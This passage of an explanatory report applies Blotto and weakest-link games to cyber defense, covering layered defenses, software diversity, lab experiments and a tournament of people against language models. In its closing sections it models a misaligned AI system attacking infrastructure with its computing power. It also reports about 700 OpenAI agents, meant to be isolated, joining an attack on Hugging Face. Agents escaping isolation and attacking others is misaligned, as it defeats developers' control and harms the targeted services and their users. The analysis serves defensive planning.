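Even a little sharing stops the ratio from growing without limit. When ρ = 1, the ratio cannot exceed 0.2/γ in this example, so it stays below 1 for a defender with γ = 0.2, however many surfaces the defender has. Full sharing is an extreme case because it would require an alert from a mail server to be as useful for protecting a payroll database as an alert from the database itself.

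Even if R0 stays constant as surfaces are added, the defender needs more investment to keep the same chance of holding them all. R0 compares the effects of small additional investments, and each new surface gives the attacker another chance. Suppose each surface would fall half the time without any AI investment, the attacker makes none, and ρ = 1. By Bono's breach formula, a 95% chance of holding all 100 surfaces requires about 108 times the defensive investment needed for a 95% chance of holding one, even with full sharing. Without sharing, it requires about 10,800 times as much. Full sharing therefore makes the required investment grow roughly in proportion to the number of surfaces, N, instead of N².

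The ratio can also worsen over time. In Bono's model, the attacker's AI wears down the defender's tools, and a larger defense gives it more to wear down. An attacker may also avoid detection by using a simple attack on a single surface, which leaves no related signals elsewhere. Bono suggests that good sharing can push attackers toward these simpler, less powerful attacks.

Supply-chain attacks largely escape shared detection. If an attacker compromises a supplier's software, the compromise reaches customers automatically, and the signals they share can help only when the attacker starts to exploit that access. Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, notes that one could count the intrusion through the software company SolarWinds as latent in 18,000 organizations or active in 110. Shared signals might have helped protect the 110, but they would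 not have stopped the compromised software from reaching the 18,000.

Bono takes γ as given and does not model the cost of raising it. One organization can connect its own monitoring systems, but organizations that share with each other must also decide who pays.

### Identical software

Healey describes a 2003 report in which security specialists warned that Microsoft's dominance had created a "software monoculture". The worms NIMDA and Slammer attacked millions of Windows computers with little guesswork, because nearly all of them had the same vulnerabilities. In simulations, cascading failures became far more likely once a single exploitable flaw was present in 43% of machines. Two products with equal market shares would each exceed that level, but three would not.

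Identical targets also make an exploit more profitable. Suppose an exploit costs an attacker 100 to develop and each of 1,000 targets is worth 1. If all the targets run the same software, the attacker can spend 100 to gain up to 1,000. If they are divided equally among 20 different systems, each exploit can gain at most 50 and is not worth developing. Variety can therefore deter attacks on targets that are each worth little, as long as each system needs its own exploit and exploits stay expensive.

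A tool can increase the advantage a defender needs without reaching every target. *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2012) adds a second kind of attack to the game in which both sides buy force and the defender must hold every target. The attacker can use ordinary force, which it can divide finely, or a cheaper kind that comes in whole units. The paper is about terrorism, and the cheaper units are suicide attackers. Each unit strikes only one target, and in equilibrium the attacker never strikes more than one target.

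In the earlier example, a company has 20 essential functions and a breach is worth 10 to the attacker. With ordinary force, the attacker strikes 20% of the time and the company's total cost, including expected losses, is 200. If the attacker can also buy a tool for 5 that provides as much force as 20 ordinary units, spending 10 gets it 40 units of force instead of 10. The formulas from Arce and colleagues then imply that it strikes 80% of the time and that the company's total cost rises to 800. The company has to guard against the stronger attack at all 20 functions, so each additional unit of force the attacker can afford costs the company 20.

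### When the shared defense fails

Some shared defenses block access to every target until the attacker gets through them. In *Individual versus overarching protection against strategic attacks*, Levitin and Hausken (2012) study systems that have both this kind of shared protection and separate protection for each element.

A gate can help a great deal under the lottery rule. In an earlier example, a defender with 100 units spread evenly over ten targets had a 39% chance of holding them all against an attacker with 10 units. Suppose the defender instead puts 50 units on a gate and 5 on each target. The attacker now has to divide its force, and its best split is about 6 units for the gate and 4 for the targets. The defender's chance of holding every target rises to 94%. If the attacker could use all 10 units at the gate and then again at the targets, the defender would still hold them all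 86% of the time.

But if the attacker knows a way around the gate, the holding probability falls to 16%, because each target has only half its former protection. The gate is still the better plan in this example unless the chance of a bypass exceeds about 71%.

Gates can also be physical or institutional. Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, give border security, public health and intelligence as examples. They note that officials may struggle to compare these with hardening individual sites. When they applied their model to critical assets in Wisconsin, they found allocations that were in some cases substantially better than the historical budget.

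A shared defense can also cause a shared failure without any attack. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update containing signatures that its software uses to recognize malware. The update crashed machines that the software was meant to protect, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organizations and government agencies.

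Microsoft attributed the wide impact to the number of CrowdStrike customers that run critical services. The share of all machines that use a product is therefore a poor measure of the harm that product can do. Repairs were also harder to distribute than the update, and Microsoft published instructions for fixing machines manually.

Releasing updates in stages limits this risk. If a faulty update for 8.5 million machines goes to 1% of them first and the fault is found before the next stage, the fault affects 85,000 machines. But the other 99% have to wait for protection. A defender may accept a delay of several hours for a routine update but not for one that fixes a flaw attackers are already using.

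### How many layers are enough?

In a layered defense, the attacker must get past several defenses to reach a single target. In *Resource Allocation in Two-Layered Cyber-Defense*, Atkinson and Kress (2023) study an attacker who must break through an outer and an inner layer before the defender detects it. If the two sides are evenly matched, the attacker gets through a single layer half the time. With two layers that require different skills, both sides split their resources equally between the layers, and the attacker gets through both only a quarter of the time. If the attacker can reuse all its resources at the second layer and the defender can't, the attacker's chance is 44%, so the second layer adds little.

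An attacker may also try many times. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks how many layers can stop a very large number of attempts. Suppose each of k layers fails to stop an attempt with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt gets through all of them with probability p^k. If M attempts are also independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

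L = 1 − (1 − p^k)^M.

When L is small, it is approximately M × p^k. To keep L fixed as M grows, the defender therefore needs about

k = log(M/L)/log(1/p) layers.

Each extra layer multiplies the number of attempts the defense can withstand by 1/p, so the number of layers needed grows only logarithmically with the number of attempts. The table shows how many layers are needed to keep the chance of a breach at or below 5%.

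| Attempts | Layers that each fail half the time | Layers that each fail one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 5 |
| 1 million | 25 | 8 |
| 1 billion | 35 | 11 |

If an attacker makes a thousand times as many attempts, the defender needs 35 weak layers instead of 25, or 40% more. The same calculation applies to more targets. A thousand targets that each face a million attempts face a billion in total, so each target needs 35 layers instead of 25. Those 35 layers are enough if one set protects every target, but if each target needs its own set, the total number of layers grows slightly faster than the number of targets.

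Attackers that learn from each attempt are harder to stop. In Lohn's model of learning, a layer stays broken once an attacker gets through it. With 15 layers that each stop 95% of new attempts, an attacker that can't learn would need more than 10^19 attempts for a good chance of success. An attacker that learns needs about 285 on average, and doubling the number of layers only doubles that average.

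Detection restores much of the benefit of layers. If each attempt has a 5% chance of revealing the attacker, and the defender then removes the attacker and repairs the layers, a learning attacker is very unlikely to complete 285 attempts. Lohn calculates that 15 such layers keep the chance of any breach below 5% against 100,000 separate attackers. Doubling any one of the number of layers, the average number of attempts needed to break each layer, or the detection rate reduces that chance to about one in 100 million. The calculation assumes that attackers don't tell one another what they have learned.

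Both results depend on the layers failing independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one flaw opens all the layers, perhaps because they use the same login system. Without that flaw, an attacker who makes a million attempts has about a 3% chance of getting through 25 weak layers. The possibility of the flaw raises the chance to about 13%, and adding layers can't bring it below 10%. To reduce it further, the defender has to stop the layers from depending on the same login system.

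Dependence between attempts has the opposite effect. Lohn notes that worms and botnets usually repeat the same technique, so their attempts against a given target tend to all fail or all succeed, and a million identical attempts are little better than one. Attackers therefore gain from scale when they vary their attempts, and defenders likewise gain from adding layers that differ from each other.

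### Should targets be alike or different?

Whether a defender should use one system or many depends partly on how many losses it can tolerate. Suppose it has ten targets and attackers have a 5% chance of finding a usable flaw in any given system. If all ten targets use the same system, one flaw lets the attackers take all ten. If each target uses a different system, the flaws are independent. The expected loss is half a target in both cases, but the chance of a serious failure can differ greatly.

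| The defender fails if it loses | One common system | Ten different systems |
|---|---|---|
| Any target | 5% | 40% |
| At least two | 5% | 9% |
| At least three | 5% | 1.2% |
| A majority | 5% | 0.0003% |

A defender that must hold every target should prefer the common system, because it gives attackers only one set of flaws to look for, while a defender that can tolerate two losses should prefer variety. This assumes that variety doesn't make each system weaker. But a defender with a fixed security budget would have less to spend on each of ten systems, which strengthens the case for a common one.

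Backup copies allow a combination of the two. Suppose 20 functions must all keep running, and each has three copies. If all 60 copies use the same system, one flaw can disable every copy. If all 60 use different systems, some function loses all three of its copies with probability 0.25%. The defender does better with only three systems, each running one copy of every function. An attacker then needs a flaw in each of the three, which has probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%. Even if dividing the defender's security work three ways raised the chance of a flaw in each system to 15%, the probability that all three had one would be only 0.34%.

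Using a different security product to protect each of three copies of a function can also limit the damage from a faulty security update, because a bad update to one product leaves the other two copies running. This fails if all three products depend on the same component, as many packages did on Log4j, so the defender has to check the products' components as well as their vendors.

This kind of variety adds proportionally less work for large organizations than for small ones. In the patching example, using three systems raises the writing time from 1,000 hours to 3,000 but leaves the work at each machine unchanged. The total nearly triples for ten machines but rises only about 4% for 100,000 machines, from 51,000 hours to 53,000.

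## How do people and AI models actually allocate in these games?

In laboratory games, people quickly learn the broad outline of good play. Weaker players leave some targets alone, stronger players cover them all, and each side wins close to its predicted share. But players also repeat themselves from round to round, and they often attack a single target when in theory they should spread the attack. In a tournament that closed to entries in November 2025, people took all the top places against AI language models, although the strongest models did better than the average person.

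### The game of 200 against 120 in the laboratory

Chowdhury and colleagues had 128 students at Purdue University play their game of 200 tokens against 120, with eight equal targets. Each student kept one role and played 15 rounds under the winner-take-all rule and 15 under the lottery rule. After every round, both players saw both allocations. In half of the sessions the pairs stayed the same, and in the other half the computer drew new pairs each round. Sessions lasted about 100 minutes, and students earned $25 on average.

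Under the winner-take-all rule, the weaker players won 29% of the targets, compared with a predicted 30%. Under the lottery rule, they won 36%, compared with a predicted 37.5%. As predicted, stronger players under winner-take-all usually put tokens on every target, while weaker players left some empty. Only 0.5% of all allocations exceeded 50 tokens, the theoretical maximum for one target. However, both groups chose very small and fairly large amounts more often than predicted.

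The lottery rule has a simpler solution, an equal split, but many students didn't use it. Stronger players put their equal share of 25 tokens on a target 45% of the time in the first five rounds and 43% in the last five. Weaker players put their equal share of 15 on a target 34% of the time at first and 37% at the end. Uneven splits earned less. One likely reason students learned slowly is that, under this rule, chance can make a good allocation lose or a bad one win.

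An average can be close to the predicted value even when individuals play badly. One side's loss is the other's gain in this game, so mistakes on the two sides can cancel out.

Avrahami and Kareev (2009), in *Do the Weak Stand a Chance?*, studied the weaker player's problem in an experiment with 144 people. They start from contests judged on only a small sample of each rival's work, as when a manager compares two salespeople on one randomly chosen day each month. If both spread their effort evenly, the less energetic one loses every comparison. By taking it easy on some days, that person can match the stronger rival on others and sometimes win. In the experiment, weaker players did tend to abandon some targets and concentrate on the rest.

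### Repeating the last allocation

The students in the game of 200 against 120 were worse at being unpredictable. A stronger player who drew a fresh amount for each target every round, from 0 to 50 in steps of half a token, would repeat a target's previous amount about 1% of the time. A weaker player following the best plan would do so about 16% of the time, because that plan leaves each target empty with probability 0.4 and two empty rounds in a row count as a repeat. The table compares these figures with the students' play under the winner-take-all rule.

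| Player | Fresh draws every round | Same opponent throughout | New opponent each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger (200 tokens) | 1% | 18% | 52% |
| Weaker (120 tokens) | 16% | 24% | 36% |

Repetition does no harm against opponents who haven't seen the earlier rounds. Players on both sides earned more if they varied what they put on each target when they faced the same opponent every round, but varying it made no difference when opponents changed. Among stronger players who met a new opponent each round, the highest earner left an amount unchanged 77 times out of a possible 112, compared with only 24 times for the highest earner with a fixed opponent.

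Players with changing opponents also put more on a target they had just won, which Chowdhury and colleagues call the "hot box" effect. The effect was small. A stronger player who had won a target with 40 tokens put about 2 more tokens there in the next round than expected from the earlier amount alone.

Stronger players also added about one token to a target for every ten that their previous opponent had sent there. This made little sense, because seven times out of eight they would face a different opponent next. Neither habit appeared when the opponent stayed the same.

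The position of a target on the screen mattered too, although all eight were identical. Under the winner-take-all rule, stronger players averaged 26.2 tokens on the first target in the row and 22.3 on the last. Weaker players averaged 16.2 and 12.0. The weaker players missed an opportunity by attacking the last target with the fewest tokens, even though it was the least defended. The students may have favored the first target because the cursor started in its box every round. Their habit of writing from left to right didn't explain the pattern.

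### Attacking and defending a weakest-link system

Kovenock and colleagues tested the weakest-link objective with 96 students and four targets. The defender won 200 tokens by holding all four targets, and the attacker won either 40 or 80 by taking at least one. Players could spend any amount up to the value of their own prize instead of having to use up a fixed budget, and they lost whatever they spent. Each student played 40 rounds under a single contest rule, half as attacker and half as defender, against randomly chosen opponents.

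| Contest rule | Attacker's prize | Attacks on one target or none | Attacks on all four | Defenses covering all four | Predicted defenses covering all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 40 | 54% | 24% | 92% | 100% |
| Lottery | 80 | 51% | 32% | 84% | 83% |
| Winner-take-all | 40 | 89% | 6% | 87% | 100% |
| Winner-take-all | 80 | 81% | 12% | 62% | 62.5% |

Under the winner-take-all rule, attackers should never strike more than one target, and they rarely did. Under the lottery rule, they should always strike all four, but more than half of the time they struck one or none. (The 2010 draft by Kovenock and colleagues gives almost 45% for the lottery rule, which is close to the share that struck exactly one target in the published version.)

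The students probably followed a simple rule of thumb. An attacker needs only one success, so putting everything into one attempt seems natural. This rule happens to be right under winner-take-all, so the good fit there doesn't show that the students had worked out the game.

Attackers as a group lost very little by striking one target instead of all four. When the prize was 40 tokens, a strike on one target earned 2.8 tokens on average and a strike on all four earned 3.1. When the prize was 80, the single strike earned slightly more. Excluding attackers who spent more than twice the predicted amount widens the gap at the 40-token prize, to 3.8 tokens for one target and 6.7 for all four. Many of the biggest spenders attacked all four targets, and their spending offset most of the advantage of spreading.

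Defenders understood that they had to protect all four targets or none, and they covered one, two or three in only 3% to 8% of rounds. When the attacker's prize was 80 under winner-take-all, they left all four undefended 30% of the time, compared with a predicted 37.5%.

The defenders' main mistake was spending too much. The worst case was the lottery rule with the larger attacker's prize, where they spent an average of 19.3 tokens per target instead of the predicted 13.1. They held all four targets 32% of the time, more than the predicted 26%, but lost an average of 14 tokens per round and would have done better to spend nothing. They spent almost the same, 19.4 per target, when the attacker's prize was only 40, though in theory they should spend less when the attacker has more to gain. Under winner-take-all, defenders did cut back when the prize was larger, from 24.4 tokens per target to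 15.8.

Attackers stayed out in 28% of rounds under winner-take-all rules when their prize was 40, although they always had enough resources to attack. Kovenock and colleagues relate this to terrorism, where long quiet periods are common. A lull in attacks doesn't necessarily mean the attacker has run short of resources.

### Thinking in features

A player who divides 100 whole units among nine targets can choose from about 350 billion allocations, far too many to compare one by one. *Multi-dimensional iterative reasoning in action* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) proposes that people decide separately about a few features of an allocation, such as how many targets to reinforce. The paper uses this idea to explain the results of a large online tournament in which each player had 120 troops.

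A player can think several steps ahead about one feature of an allocation and be naive about another. For example, a player choosing the last digit may expect many opponents to send round numbers such as 20, and so send 21 to win those contests for one extra unit. A player who expects others to think of this sends 22. The same player may give no such thought to how many targets to reinforce.

*Colonel Blotto's Top Secret Files* analyzes tournaments with 6,500 people from two populations and uses their response times as a clue to their reasoning. Arad and Penczynski (2024) found more direct evidence in *Multi-dimensional reasoning in competitive resource allocation games*. People played in teams of two, and the researchers read the messages that teammates exchanged before choosing. The vast majority discussed features of strategies rather than particular allocations.

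In these tournaments, a tied target counted as lost for both players, so one side's gain was not always the other's loss. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) explains that the standard solutions don't apply directly to such a game. The tournaments therefore don't measure how close people come to the equilibria described earlier.

### People against language models

In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) compared people with language models in three tournaments. Each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states and used that same allocation in one match against every other entry. The entrant with more trips to a state won it, a tie gave each side half, and whoever won more states won the match.

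The researchers recruited people through YouTube and social networks and offered the best of them a signed popular science book. In all, 215 people submitted at least one valid entry. Their median age was 23, and most had studied science, computing or economics. Entries closed on November 2, 2025.

Only people took part in the first tournament. The second added one entry from each of about two dozen models. The third had 207 entries from people and 207 from 26 models. People took the top ten places in both mixed tournaments.

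One person's allocation won the first two tournaments and came fourth in the third:

(4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5, 13)

The winning allocation puts 85 trips on five of the nine states, a bare majority, and divides the other 15 among the remaining four. The obvious opponent to prepare for is an equal split, which sends 11 trips to eight states and 12 to the ninth. The winning allocation beats an equal split 5 to 4 because it sends more than 12 trips to each of its five main states.

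The small amounts help against opponents who concentrate even more. Suppose the opponent sends 20 trips to each of the first five states and none to the rest. The winning allocation loses the first four states, wins the fifth by 21 to 20 and wins the last four unopposed, for a 5 to 4 victory. With no trips to the sixth and eighth states, it would tie those two and lose 5 to 4.

About half of the people's entries had five states with more than 11 trips, but only 19% of the models' entries in the third tournament did. Another 27% of the models' entries had exactly one such state, as a nearly equal split does. According to the published percentages, a further 27% had none, so they used at most 99 of their 100 trips. Less than 9% of the people's entries had one such state or none.

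The models also favored the same few numbers. In the third tournament, 43% of the amounts they chose ended in 1, compared with 18.5% for people. Many of the models' amounts were between 10 and 12, all of which lose to an opponent who sends 13 trips to the same state.

However, the top ten places give a one-sided picture of the models. The table shows average results in the third tournament, where each entry played 413 matches. A win was worth one point and a tie half a point, so the people's average can be calculated from the models' published averages.

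| Entrant | Average points | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry by a person | 357 | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 294 | 71% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 291 | 70% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 277 | 67% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 268 | 65% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 238 | 58% |
| Average person | 238 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 178 | 43% |
| Average model entry | 175 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 67 | 16% |

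Four models clearly beat the average person, and a fifth did equally well. The models' low overall average came largely from older and smaller models, which also broke the rules more often, for example by allocating more than 100 trips. The researchers had to replace their invalid entries.

People's entries also varied more than the models' did, which helped people reach the top because some entries were likely to do unusually well against the field, even if others did badly. The models' entries were similar, and most of them lost to the same opponents.

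The experiment's conditions may also have held the models back. Each had to reply in a fixed format that put the allocation before the explanation, so a model that didn't reason before answering had to choose its numbers before working through the problem. People could think until the deadline. Dagaev and colleagues note that other prompts, repeated attempts or feedback could have changed the results. A model that can write and run code could also test candidate allocations against thousands of plausible opponents before choosing one, but this experiment didn't allow that.

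For these reasons, and because the entries are more than a year old, the tournament is weak evidence about what current AI systems can do. It also tested a different skill from the one a defender needs. Entrants had to guess what a large crowd would submit and find a fixed allocation that beat most of those entries, whereas a defender facing one observant attacker needs an allocation that stays good when the attacker adapts. An equilibrium strategy would win at least half its matches on average against any field, but the tournament rewarded exploiting weak opponents, and the best entrants won far more than half.

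The results show how much the objective matters. In the third tournament, people who put more than 11 trips on each of seven states won 5.6 states per match on average, while those who did so on five states won 4.9. Yet the five-state plans scored about 44 more points, after adjusting for differences such as age and education. A seven-state plan beats an equal split by a wide margin, but a wide win earns no more points than a narrow one, and the plan often loses to opponents who concentrate on five states.

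### The same model in different languages

In *Skill Issue* (August 2026), Cheng, Gaber and colleagues used Blotto and five other games to test whether a model plays equally well in every language. They tested Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3-4B and Ministral 3 3B, three small models that anyone can download. Each model played against a copy of itself, and the two copies could receive the rules and results in different languages. In Blotto, each side divided 20 units among three targets over a series of up to nine rounds, and won a round by taking most of the targets.

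The researchers scored each language by wins minus losses, divided by the number of games, so scores could range from −1 to 1. In Blotto, the gap between the best and worst of the eight languages was 0.44 for Gemma, 1.28 for Ministral and 1.48 for Qwen. Without draws, a gap of 1.48 could mean that the model won 87% of its games in its best language and 13% in its worst. Blotto had the largest average gap of the six games, more than twice the next largest.

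Some of this gap may come from arithmetic and formatting rather than strategy. Each allocation had to add up to exactly 20, and a model that submitted an invalid one and failed to correct it lost the whole game. Across all six games, the models did best in English on average, and Hebrew was consistently among their weakest languages. When Gemma received two board games in German but reasoned in English, it recovered 61% and 89% of the performance it had lost in German. The researchers didn't report this test for Blotto.

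Language could also have affected the tournament against people, since Dagaev and colleagues asked the models to explain their choices in Russian. But Cheng and colleagues warn that larger models may behave differently from the small ones they tested. Anyone who uses a small model to allocate defenses should at least test it in the language it will use.

### Errors a defender can exploit and errors it may make

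Repeating the same allocation is the error most likely to carry over from the laboratory to a real defense. The students could change their numbers freely but often left them alone. A real defender has to rewrite schedules and move equipment to change its allocation, so it has more reason to keep the same one.

Suppose a defender with 200 units and eight targets draws each amount uniformly between 0 and 50, but keeps the previous amount 52% of the time, as the stronger students did against changing opponents. An attacker who saw 10 units at a target in the last round sends 10.5. It is certain to win if the amount hasn't changed, and otherwise it wins 21% of the time, so its overall chance is

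0.52 + 0.48 × 0.21 = 0.62.

The chance would be 0.21 against a defender who draws a fresh allocation every time, and 0.35 against one who repeats allocations at the 18% rate that students showed against a fixed opponent.

The students repeated their choices most when their next opponent was unlikely to have seen the earlier ones. A defender that faces many unrelated attackers may also repeat its choices, but one attacker may have been watching for weeks, or several may share what they have seen. Software that draws each allocation at random, like the software the Los Angeles airport police used, prevents this error whether a person or an AI model is in charge.

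Attackers repeat themselves too, but defenders gain less from this. Weaker students with a fixed opponent repeated an amount 24% of the time, not far above the 16% expected from independent draws. Reinforcing the last target attacked is therefore a poor habit against a persistent attacker who varies its choices. It also lets the attacker draw defenses away from other targets.

Attackers' preference for striking one target under the lottery rule helps the defender without any change of plan. In the earlier example with ten targets, it raises the defender's chance of holding them all from 39% to 50%. An even defense is right whether the attacker concentrates or spreads its force, unless the defender knows which target the attacker prefers. The defender would be unwise to count on the 50% chance, because an attacker who does the calculation will spread its force.

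Real defenders might not overspend as the students did, since the students risked only a few dollars and some may have paid extra for the pleasure of winning. The students also failed to cut spending under the lottery rule when the attacker's prize doubled, which is more relevant to real defenders. An organization can make the same mistake if it sets its security budget by what a system is worth to itself and ignores an increase in what an attacker would gain by breaking in.

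All the targets in these experiments were equally valuable, so the results don't show whether people would divide a defense well between a power plant and an office. The experiments also used few targets. An organization with a thousand servers can easily overlook one, but a defender looking at four boxes on one screen is unlikely to leave one out by accident, which may be why the students almost always covered all or none.

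## What do the models say about AI systems defending infrastructure and institutions?

If computing power is equally useful to attackers and defenders, AI systems that defend many separate targets need about 91% of both sides' combined computing power to keep 95% of the targets' total value. To have a 95% chance of holding every target, they need 99.0% if there are 10 targets and 99.9% if there are 100. They may need less if they can find and fix most of the flaws in their software, and more if they belong to separate institutions and can't put computing power wherever an attack is most likely.

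### From troops to computing power

The attacker may be a person or government misusing an AI system, or a misaligned system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. With more computing power, either side can run more AI agents or let each agent work on a problem for longer. Computing power fits the rules of a Blotto game well because its owner can divide it finely, and an hour of it used to attack a hospital can't also be used to attack a bank.

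The targets are the systems an attacker has to compromise separately, such as a hospital's patient records, a substation's controls or a bank's payment system. One institution can contain hundreds of them. An attacker that saves money and then briefly rents many processors has roughly an average budget, while one that has taken over a fixed set of machines has a hard budget.

If the defender's budget is r times the attacker's, the defender has r/(1 + r) of the computing power the two sides use against each other. The table lists this share for each ratio that gives a 95% result. The hard-budget figure for the counting objective applies to 20 or more targets.

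| Defender's aim | Winner-take-all, average budgets | Winner-take-all, hard budgets | Lottery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 95% of the value | 91% | 91% | 95% |
| 95% chance of holding all of 10 targets | 99.0% | 91% | 99.5% |
| 95% chance of holding all of 100 targets | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.95% |
| 95% chance of holding all of 1,000 targets | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.995% |

In the first column, an attacker needs 9% of the computing power to take 5% of the value, but only 0.1% for a 5% chance of bringing down a system that fails if any one of its 100 targets falls.

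If the defender's computing power is twice as effective as the attacker's, the defender needs half the ratio. That lowers the share it needs from 91% to 83% under the counting objective, and from 99.9% to 99.8% with 100 targets that must all hold. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, gives one reason to expect such an advantage. A defender can run a large AI model on its own network and scan everything there. An attacker inside that network has to use a small model or send data out to a larger one, and either choice limits what it can do without being noticed. The defender loses this advantage when the attacker looks for flaws in publicly available software, because the attacker can do that on its own machines.

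These shares cover only the computing power that each side uses in the contest. Suppose a misaligned system controls 0.1% of the world's computing power and uses all of it to attack. The defenders control the rest but use only 1% of it for defense, because most of it serves their customers. The budget ratio is then about 10 instead of 999. That is enough to keep 95% of the value of separate targets, but with average budgets it gives only a 5% chance of success when 100 targets must all hold.

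AI agents can also converge on one target, as attackers do in the guerrilla strategy. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR (2026), an independent evaluator. The agents were among about 1,200 that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another. A defender would need 70,000 agents to match 700 at each of 100 such platforms.

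### Which losses are final?

The share a defender needs depends heavily on how many of its targets must hold. Many cyberattacks have caused losses the victims could repair. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, describes attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 that left hundreds of thousands without electricity. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did more than $10 billion of damage around the world. The power came back and businesses rebuilt their systems, so the counting objective describes these losses fairly well.

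Other losses cannot be reversed, such as the theft of a secret or the wide spread of a pathogen. If ten laboratories keep the same dangerous design, a theft from one is as bad as a theft from all ten. The defender therefore has a weakest-link objective, and giving an eleventh laboratory a copy makes the design harder to protect.

Many systems can survive a few losses at once. If a power company can keep its customers supplied after losing any nine of its 100 substations, it needs 91% of the two sides' combined resources to guarantee supply against an attacker with a hard budget. If losing even one substation would interrupt supply, it would need 99.0%.

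Lohn gives secure backups, manual controls and paper ballots as examples of preparations that limit the damage from an attack. They can let the defender manage for a while without a target it would otherwise have to hold. Replacing people with AI can make a target harder to do without. Lohn points out that after an attack, people would struggle to take over autonomous vehicles that have no steering wheels, and that workers may lose the skills they would need to run other systems by hand.

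A defender with both kinds of target can protect them to different standards. Suppose 5 of its 10,000 targets must all hold and it can recover from losses at the others. With average budgets, it can spread 50 times the attacker's total resources across the five and 10 times across the rest. Whatever the attacker does, the defender then has at least a 95% chance of holding all five and expects to keep at least 95% of the value of the others. This takes 98.4% of the two sides' combined computing power. Having the same chance of holding all 10,000 would take 99.999%.

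### Why attackers may gain from better AI

Traditional security software costs very little to run on one more machine. Withers argues that AI may change this, because the most capable models use a lot of computing power and often do better the longer they run. The cost of defending with them would then grow with the number of systems to protect, while an attacker could still afford to use the best model against a single system.

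Suppose a thorough search of one system for flaws costs $10,000. A defender with 1,000 systems would have to spend $10 million to search them all, while an attacker could search just one. If the defender has only $1 million, it can search 100 systems thoroughly or spend $1,000 on every system.

Falling prices help the defender catch up. Withers reports that the price of a given level of AI capability had fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. At that rate, a year later, the $10 million search would cost $1 million. But by then the attacker may have a better model, which matters if it finds important flaws that the last one missed. Withers expects each new model to do so, because complex software has an effectively inexhaustible supply of flaws. Withers also thinks that AI had helped defenders on balance up to 2025, and gives the case for attackers more space because of the stakes, not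 because the evidence for it is stronger.

Many organizations also fail to use existing defenses. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for firms with old software, few security staff and slow patching. They cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year.

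Murphy and Stone argue that such firms have escaped many attacks because skilled attackers are scarce and can earn more elsewhere. Suppose an attack costs $5,000 in skilled labor and has a one in ten chance of extracting $20,000 from a small firm. The attacker would lose $3,000 on average, and so would leave the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attack makes $1,500 on average.

In the game where both sides buy force, cutting the attacker's costs to a tenth has the same effect as making a breach ten times as valuable to it. The company with 20 essential functions loses 1,000 in a breach that is worth 10 to the attacker. With the lower costs, the attacker always strikes and succeeds 75% of the time instead of 10%. The company could restore the earlier odds only if its own protection costs also fell to a tenth. Murphy and Stone expect trailing-edge firms to invest more in defense,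 but probably only after attacks have done substantial damage.

The argument also applies outside software. A capable attacker could turn to engineered pathogens, financial fraud or propaganda, and defending against each takes different expertise and equipment. If the attacker is capable in every domain and society can't recover from a failure in any one, a defender that succeeds in nine out of ten still loses. Society might not recover from some pathogens, but most frauds do limited damage.

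### Can attackers run out of flaws?

In a General Lotto game, doubling both budgets changes nothing, because only their ratio matters. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, study conflicts in which the total matters too. In their model of cyberattacks, a system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, and what one side finds has no connection with what the other finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. As long as A and D are no larger than N, the average number is

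A × (1 − D/N).

The table shows what happens in a system with 1,000 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90 |
| 300 | 210 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 700 | 210 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

When both sides search more, the attacker benefits at first, because they rarely find the same flaws. Once the defender has found half of all the flaws, further searching by both sides helps the defender.

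Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern in a model of an invasion. The attacker can strike at any of ten points along a border, neither side can usefully put more than one unit at any point, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at a point to break through there. If each side has 3 units, the defender puts 0.3 at every point, and the attacker breaks through at three points by sending one unit to each. If each side has 5, the defender puts half a unit at every point, and the attacker can't break through anywhere, even if its army keeps growing. In a standard Blotto game, by contrast, a defender needs ten times the attacker's force to be certain of holding ten targets.

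If there is a limit to how much force is useful at each target, the defender therefore doesn't need to keep committing more resources than the attacker. Computing power would have such a limit if a long enough search for software flaws stopped finding new ones. Withers doubts that this will happen with the way software is currently written, while Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that the number of flaws is finite.

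Even if the number of flaws is finite, a defender that must prevent every breach has to find nearly all of them. If a system has 1,000 flaws and the attacker finds 10, the defender has to find 995 to reduce the average number the attacker can use to 0.05.

The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search. Murphy and Stone object that software changes constantly and that even security fixes can introduce flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the long run to favor defense only if defenders can find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

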